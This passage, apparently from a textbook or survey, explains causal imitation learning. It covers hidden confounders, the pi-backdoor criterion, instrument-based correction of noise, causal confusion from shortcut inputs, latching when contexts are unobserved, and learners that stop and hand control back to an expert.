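Hidden information does not always matter. If the lamp influenced the worker's choice but had no bearing on which chute was correct, copying the recorded frequencies would earn the same reward as the worker. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give an exact test for whether hidden information matters in a single decision. The test uses a causal diagram, in which an arrow runs from each variable to those it directly affects.

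1. Draw the diagram, including the hidden variables and the reward.
2. Delete every arrow that starts at the action.
3. Look for a set $Z$ of variables that the learner can use as inputs, such that the remaining diagram implies that the action and the reward are independent given $Z$.

This condition is the $\pi$-backdoor criterion. Deleting the arrows removes the action's effect on the reward, so any remaining connection between the two comes from shared causes. If $Z$ accounts for all of these causes, the learner earns the expert's reward by copying the expert's action probabilities given $Z$. If no such set exists, no policy computed from the recordings matches the expert in every environment consistent with the diagram.

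Their example uses drone footage of a highway. The footage shows the positions and speeds of the cars, but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver also watches. The light affects both the driver's action and whether that action is right, so the test fails. In a version where every quantity is 0 or 1, the driver always gets a reward of 1, while a perfect copy of the driver's recorded behavior gets 0.5. The positions and speeds would be enough if the light affected only the driver's action.

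Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash (2023), in *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations*, show that the learner needs to check only one candidate for $Z$, the set of all its permitted inputs that directly or indirectly affect the action or the reward. They also consider hidden variables that matter only some of the time. For example, a driver's speed normally depends on the speed limit, which the recordings might omit, but in heavy traffic it depends on the other cars. Using such facts makes imitation possible in more cases, but deciding whether it is possible becomes NP-hard.

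A failed test rules out a general guarantee, but the loss may still be small. If the lamp were green for 99% of parcels, always going left would lose only 0.01. Zhang and colleagues also show that the particular probabilities in the recordings sometimes permit exact imitation when the diagram alone does not. In practice, the larger difficulty is supplying the diagram, because recordings alone do not generally determine it.

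### Noise that the expert does not see

The expert can see the lamp and the learner cannot, but other variables are hidden from both and distort the fitted policy in a different way. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) treat both kinds of variable together in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*. In their example, airline staff set ticket prices using knowledge of seasonal demand that the data lacks. The recorded prices also vary with fluctuating operating costs, which the staff do not know when they set their margins.

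Write the recorded action as $a_t = \pi^*(s_t, u_t) + w_t$, where the expert sees $u_t$ but not the noise $w_t$. Fitting the actions to the history $h_t$ by squared error gives

$$\mathbb{E}[a_t \mid h_t] = \mathbb{E}[\pi^*(s_t, u_t) \mid h_t] + \mathbb{E}[w_t \mid h_t].$$

The first term averages the expert's intended action over the values of $u_t$ consistent with the history, which is the best a learner can do under this loss. The second term is a bias. It would be zero if the noise were unrelated to the history, but the history contains information about noise that affects both states and actions.

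Suppose the expert's rule is to choose an action equal to the state. The same noise $w$ enters both, so that $s = x + w$ and $a = s + w$, where $x$ and $w$ are independent and vary equally. The best-fitting line through the recordings then has slope

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a, s)}{\mathrm{Var}(s)} = 1 + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathrm{Var}(w)} = 1.5.$$

A learner that fits this line reacts 50% too strongly, and more recordings only make it more certain of the wrong slope.

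Statisticians correct such biases with an instrument, a variable $z$ that is related to the state but not to the noise. Here $\mathrm{Cov}(a,z)/\mathrm{Cov}(s,z)$ is 1, the correct slope. Shao and colleagues use the earlier part of the episode as the instrument. If noise more than a few steps old has no connection with the current noise, the history up to $k$ steps ago can help predict the current state without predicting the noise. The learner then looks for a policy that satisfies

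$$\mathbb{E}[a_t - \pi(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}] = 0.$$

This requires no interaction, but it requires additive noise and an upper bound on how long the noise persists. For a deterministic expert, the loss is at most $H^2(c\,\varepsilon\,\nu + 2\delta)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error in satisfying the equation, $\nu$ is larger for weaker instruments, $c$ depends on the noise distribution, and $\delta$ measures how uncertain the learner remains about the expert's private information after seeing the history. More recordings can reduce $\varepsilon$ but not $\delta$.

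In a simulated version of the ticket example, with 40 recordings of 500 steps, ordinary behavior cloning did little better than a random policy, even with access to the history. The corrected method came closest to the expert. Its advantage shrank as the noise persisted longer, because the learner had to rely on older and less informative history. Shao and colleagues caution that the assumptions do not suit every field, such as healthcare, where noise is typically not additive.

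### Traces of the expert's own actions

A learner can also fail because its input contains too much. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. Suppose the expert brakes ten times in 1,000 steps, for 20 steps each time. This rule is wrong only when the expert starts or stops braking, so it predicts 98% of the actions correctly. When the network drives, it never brakes, because the light never comes on.

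De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification, since the network treats an effect of braking as its cause. They reproduced the problem in several standard tasks by adding the previous action to the input. In Atari games, they displayed that action as a small number in the corner of the screen. Learners with this input needed many more demonstrations to reach the same reward or failed altogether. In Pong, the added input improved prediction on held-out recordings but lowered the score.

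They also cite Wang and colleagues, who trained networks to drive in a video game with and without the car's past positions as input.

| Input | Loss on held-out recordings | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With past positions | 0.834 | 145 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| Without past positions | 0.989 | 269 | 1.3 | 3.4 |

In theory, enough recordings should eliminate the brake-light error if the camera shows everything the driver reacts to and the policy class contains the driver's rule. The shortcut predicts wrongly whenever the driver starts to brake, and the log-loss guarantee still holds when the state includes irrelevant details. In practice, the policy may come to rely on the shortcut long before it learns to recognize pedestrians. If the driver reacts to something outside the camera's view, the brake light may be the best predictor available, in which case more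 data does not remove the problem.

As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues train one network to work with any subset of its inputs. With $n$ inputs, it represents $2^n$ possible sets of causes, each giving a different policy. The learner then chooses among these policies by asking the expert about a few states where they disagree, or by running them and comparing their rewards. Neither option is available to a learner that has only demonstrations.

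The problem persists in robotics, though not in every case. *BPP* (2026) reports that adding past observations often hurts imitation and that most high-performing robot policies use only the current observation. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), however, policies with longer histories worked without special treatment in all but one task. The researchers suspect causal confusion in that task, made worse by sparse graphics in which different states looked alike.

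### Inferring the hidden information from history

Sometimes a learner can find out what the expert knew only from earlier observations and actions in an episode. For example, a driver who knows that the road is icy brakes early, and a learner who doesn't know this could discover the ice from how the car responds. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) study tasks in which a hidden context stays fixed during an episode and the observations gradually reveal it.

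The simplest task has five levers, one of which is correct in each episode, and the expert knows which one. After every pull, a signal indicates whether the lever was correct, but the signal is sometimes wrong. The learner sees all past pulls and signals, which should eventually be enough to identify the correct lever.

Suppose the expert pulls the correct lever 90% of the time and each wrong one 2.5% of the time. Each recorded pull of a lever then multiplies the odds that it is the correct one, relative to any other lever, by $90/2.5 = 36$. Behavior cloning with unlimited data learns to use this evidence. But at the start of its own episode, the learner pulls a lever at random, then treats that pull as evidence, as if the expert had made it.

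If the signal is wrong 1% of the time, a negative signal divides the odds by 99, which outweighs the factor of 36, and the learner tends to move on. If the signal is wrong 10% of the time, a negative signal divides the odds by only 9, so the learner's odds on a lever that has just failed still rise fourfold. It keeps pulling that lever, which is known as latching. The two effects balance when the signal is wrong once in 37 times, or about 2.7%. With an expert who pulls the correct lever only 60% of the time, the balance point rises to about 14%, because each pull is weaker evidence.

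Swamy and colleagues found such sharp thresholds in simulation. In one setting beyond the threshold, the offline learner still did no better than chance after 2,000 steps. The interactive learner inferred the context only from the signals, not from its own pulls, and matched the expert wherever the signals were informative at all.

This is consistent with the earlier guarantees, which assume that the environment responds the same way whoever acts. Here the expert knows the context, so its pulls mostly produce positive signals, while the learner's random pulls do not.

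For long episodes, Swamy and colleagues bound the average loss per step. An interactive learner's bound depends only on its error late in the episode, multiplied by the loss incurred in recovering from a mistake, so early errors do not matter in the long run. The offline bound adds up the errors from the whole episode, and in some problems the loss is that large. These results favor interaction only if the history eventually reveals the context and the learner can recover from early mistakes.

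Another experiment used simulated running robots whose target speed only the expert could see. Behavior cloning did worse with five steps of history than with none. DAgger showed no such sharp decline, and with history it eventually predicted the expert's actions better.

### Deployment under changed conditions

Misleading inputs do the most harm when conditions change after training. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, simulate robots walking through mazes with a compass that wind disturbs. In the recordings, an eastward gust may move the needle and also make the expert turn right. A learner that links the needle's movement to turning right will steer into walls when the wind changes. Methods that used the compass almost never reached the goal.

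Tagor and colleagues use a version of the backdoor criterion for sequences of decisions to exclude the compass from the learner's inputs. Behavior cloning on the remaining inputs achieved 88.9% of the expert's success rate in a maze that took about 300 steps, 71.2% in one that took about 700, and 30.8% in a different robot's maze that took over 1,000. Choosing the right inputs therefore did not prevent the learner's errors from compounding. Their new methods, which also learn by acting in the environment, averaged about 90% of the expert's success rate.

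Sometimes no choice of inputs is enough. In *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021) consider a learner that can see the context when it acts but not in the recordings. The mix of contexts may also differ between the recordings and deployment.

Suppose a clinic treats patients of types A and B, and its records show that 70% received drug 1 and the rest drug 2, but leave out each patient's type. The doctor may have given drug 1 to type A and drug 2 to type B, with type A making up 70% of patients, or done the opposite, with type A making up only 30%. Both explanations fit the records equally well, but a learner that prescribes by type using the wrong one will give every future patient the wrong drug.

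Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the context does not affect the transitions and there are at least as many contexts as actions. Two expert policies can then produce the same recordings, and a policy that is optimal under one reward can be the worst possible under another. Letting the learner act in the environment without seeing rewards does not help. If instead only the transitions depend on the context, and every context at deployment also occurred in the recordings, then any deterministic policy that reproduces the recorded frequencies of states and actions is optimal.

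A change in measuring equipment can cause similar trouble. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (Bo and Ghassami, 2026) gives the example of hospitals that calibrate their devices differently. It proposes that the learner choose the action the expert would take most often in the visible state if the hidden condition followed its distribution in the whole population. This target does not depend on how the devices work. The learner uses the noisy measurements in the recordings to estimate the target but does not use measurements to choose actions, so it gives up information that would be useful if the devices stayed the same.

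### Stopping instead of acting

If the new environment leads to states that the recordings never covered, the learner may have no basis for choosing an action. *Learning When to Stop* allows it to stop. In its setting, the expert follows the same policy in both environments and the learner sees the full state, but the dynamics may change in any way. The learner receives ordinary recordings from the training environment and state-only recordings of the expert in the new one, such as dashcam footage from a new city without the steering commands.

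The learner must be complete and sound. Completeness means that it rarely stops in the training environment. Soundness means that in the new environment, its cost up to the point where it stops is not much higher than the expert's would be under the same stopping rule. SeqRejectron is the algorithm for deterministic experts.

1. Find all policies in the class that agree with every recorded action, and choose one to act.
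2. Select a small committee from the others, using the state-only recordings.
3. Act as long as the whole committee agrees with the chosen action, and stop at the first disagreement.

The expert's policy is one of those that fit the recordings, but the learner does not know which. So on almost all of the new recordings, the committee must object at least as early as any one of these policies would.

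A small committee is enough, by a symmetry argument. If 20 policies are drawn independently from the same distribution and 19 of them form the committee, the remaining policy is no more likely than the others to be the first to object. It therefore objects strictly before every committee member with probability at most 1/20. By a result from game theory, it follows that there is a way of choosing committees at random that works against every policy. The size of the committee does not depend on the number of states, the number of policies or the length of the episode.

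With $n$ recordings of each kind, the stopping rate in the training environment and the excess cost in the new one (as a share of the maximum cost) are both at most of order $\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/n}$, up to logarithmic factors. When the environment does not change, behavior cloning achieves a rate of $\log|\Pi|/n$. The theorem's constants are large. For the earlier class of $2^{100}$ policies, about 290,000 recordings of each kind guarantee, with 95% probability, a stopping rate below 7% and an excess cost below 29% of the maximum.

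If the expert acts at random, reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ can require on the order of $1/\varepsilon^3$ labeled recordings, even for a single decision. The paper also gives weaker guarantees for cases where the expert is outside the policy class or the two environments have different experts.

A learner could satisfy soundness by stopping immediately in the new environment, because soundness does not limit how often it stops. The paper bounds the stopping rate only when the change in dynamics is limited. Stopping may itself be dangerous, for example in the fast lane of a highway, so the paper also analyzes a version in which the expert takes over and the cost of the rest of the episode counts too. This guards against handing over the car when it is too late for the expert to recover, but it requires an expert on standby.

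In a simulated lunar lander test, the learner trained without wind and then had to land in wind. It had 30 recordings of each kind and a committee of three, selected by a simpler method than the theory describes. With a suitable disagreement threshold, it almost never handed over control in the training environment but often did in wind, which reduced the cost compared with plain behavior cloning. With a higher threshold, it handed over less often, and the cost rose toward that of the learner acting alone.
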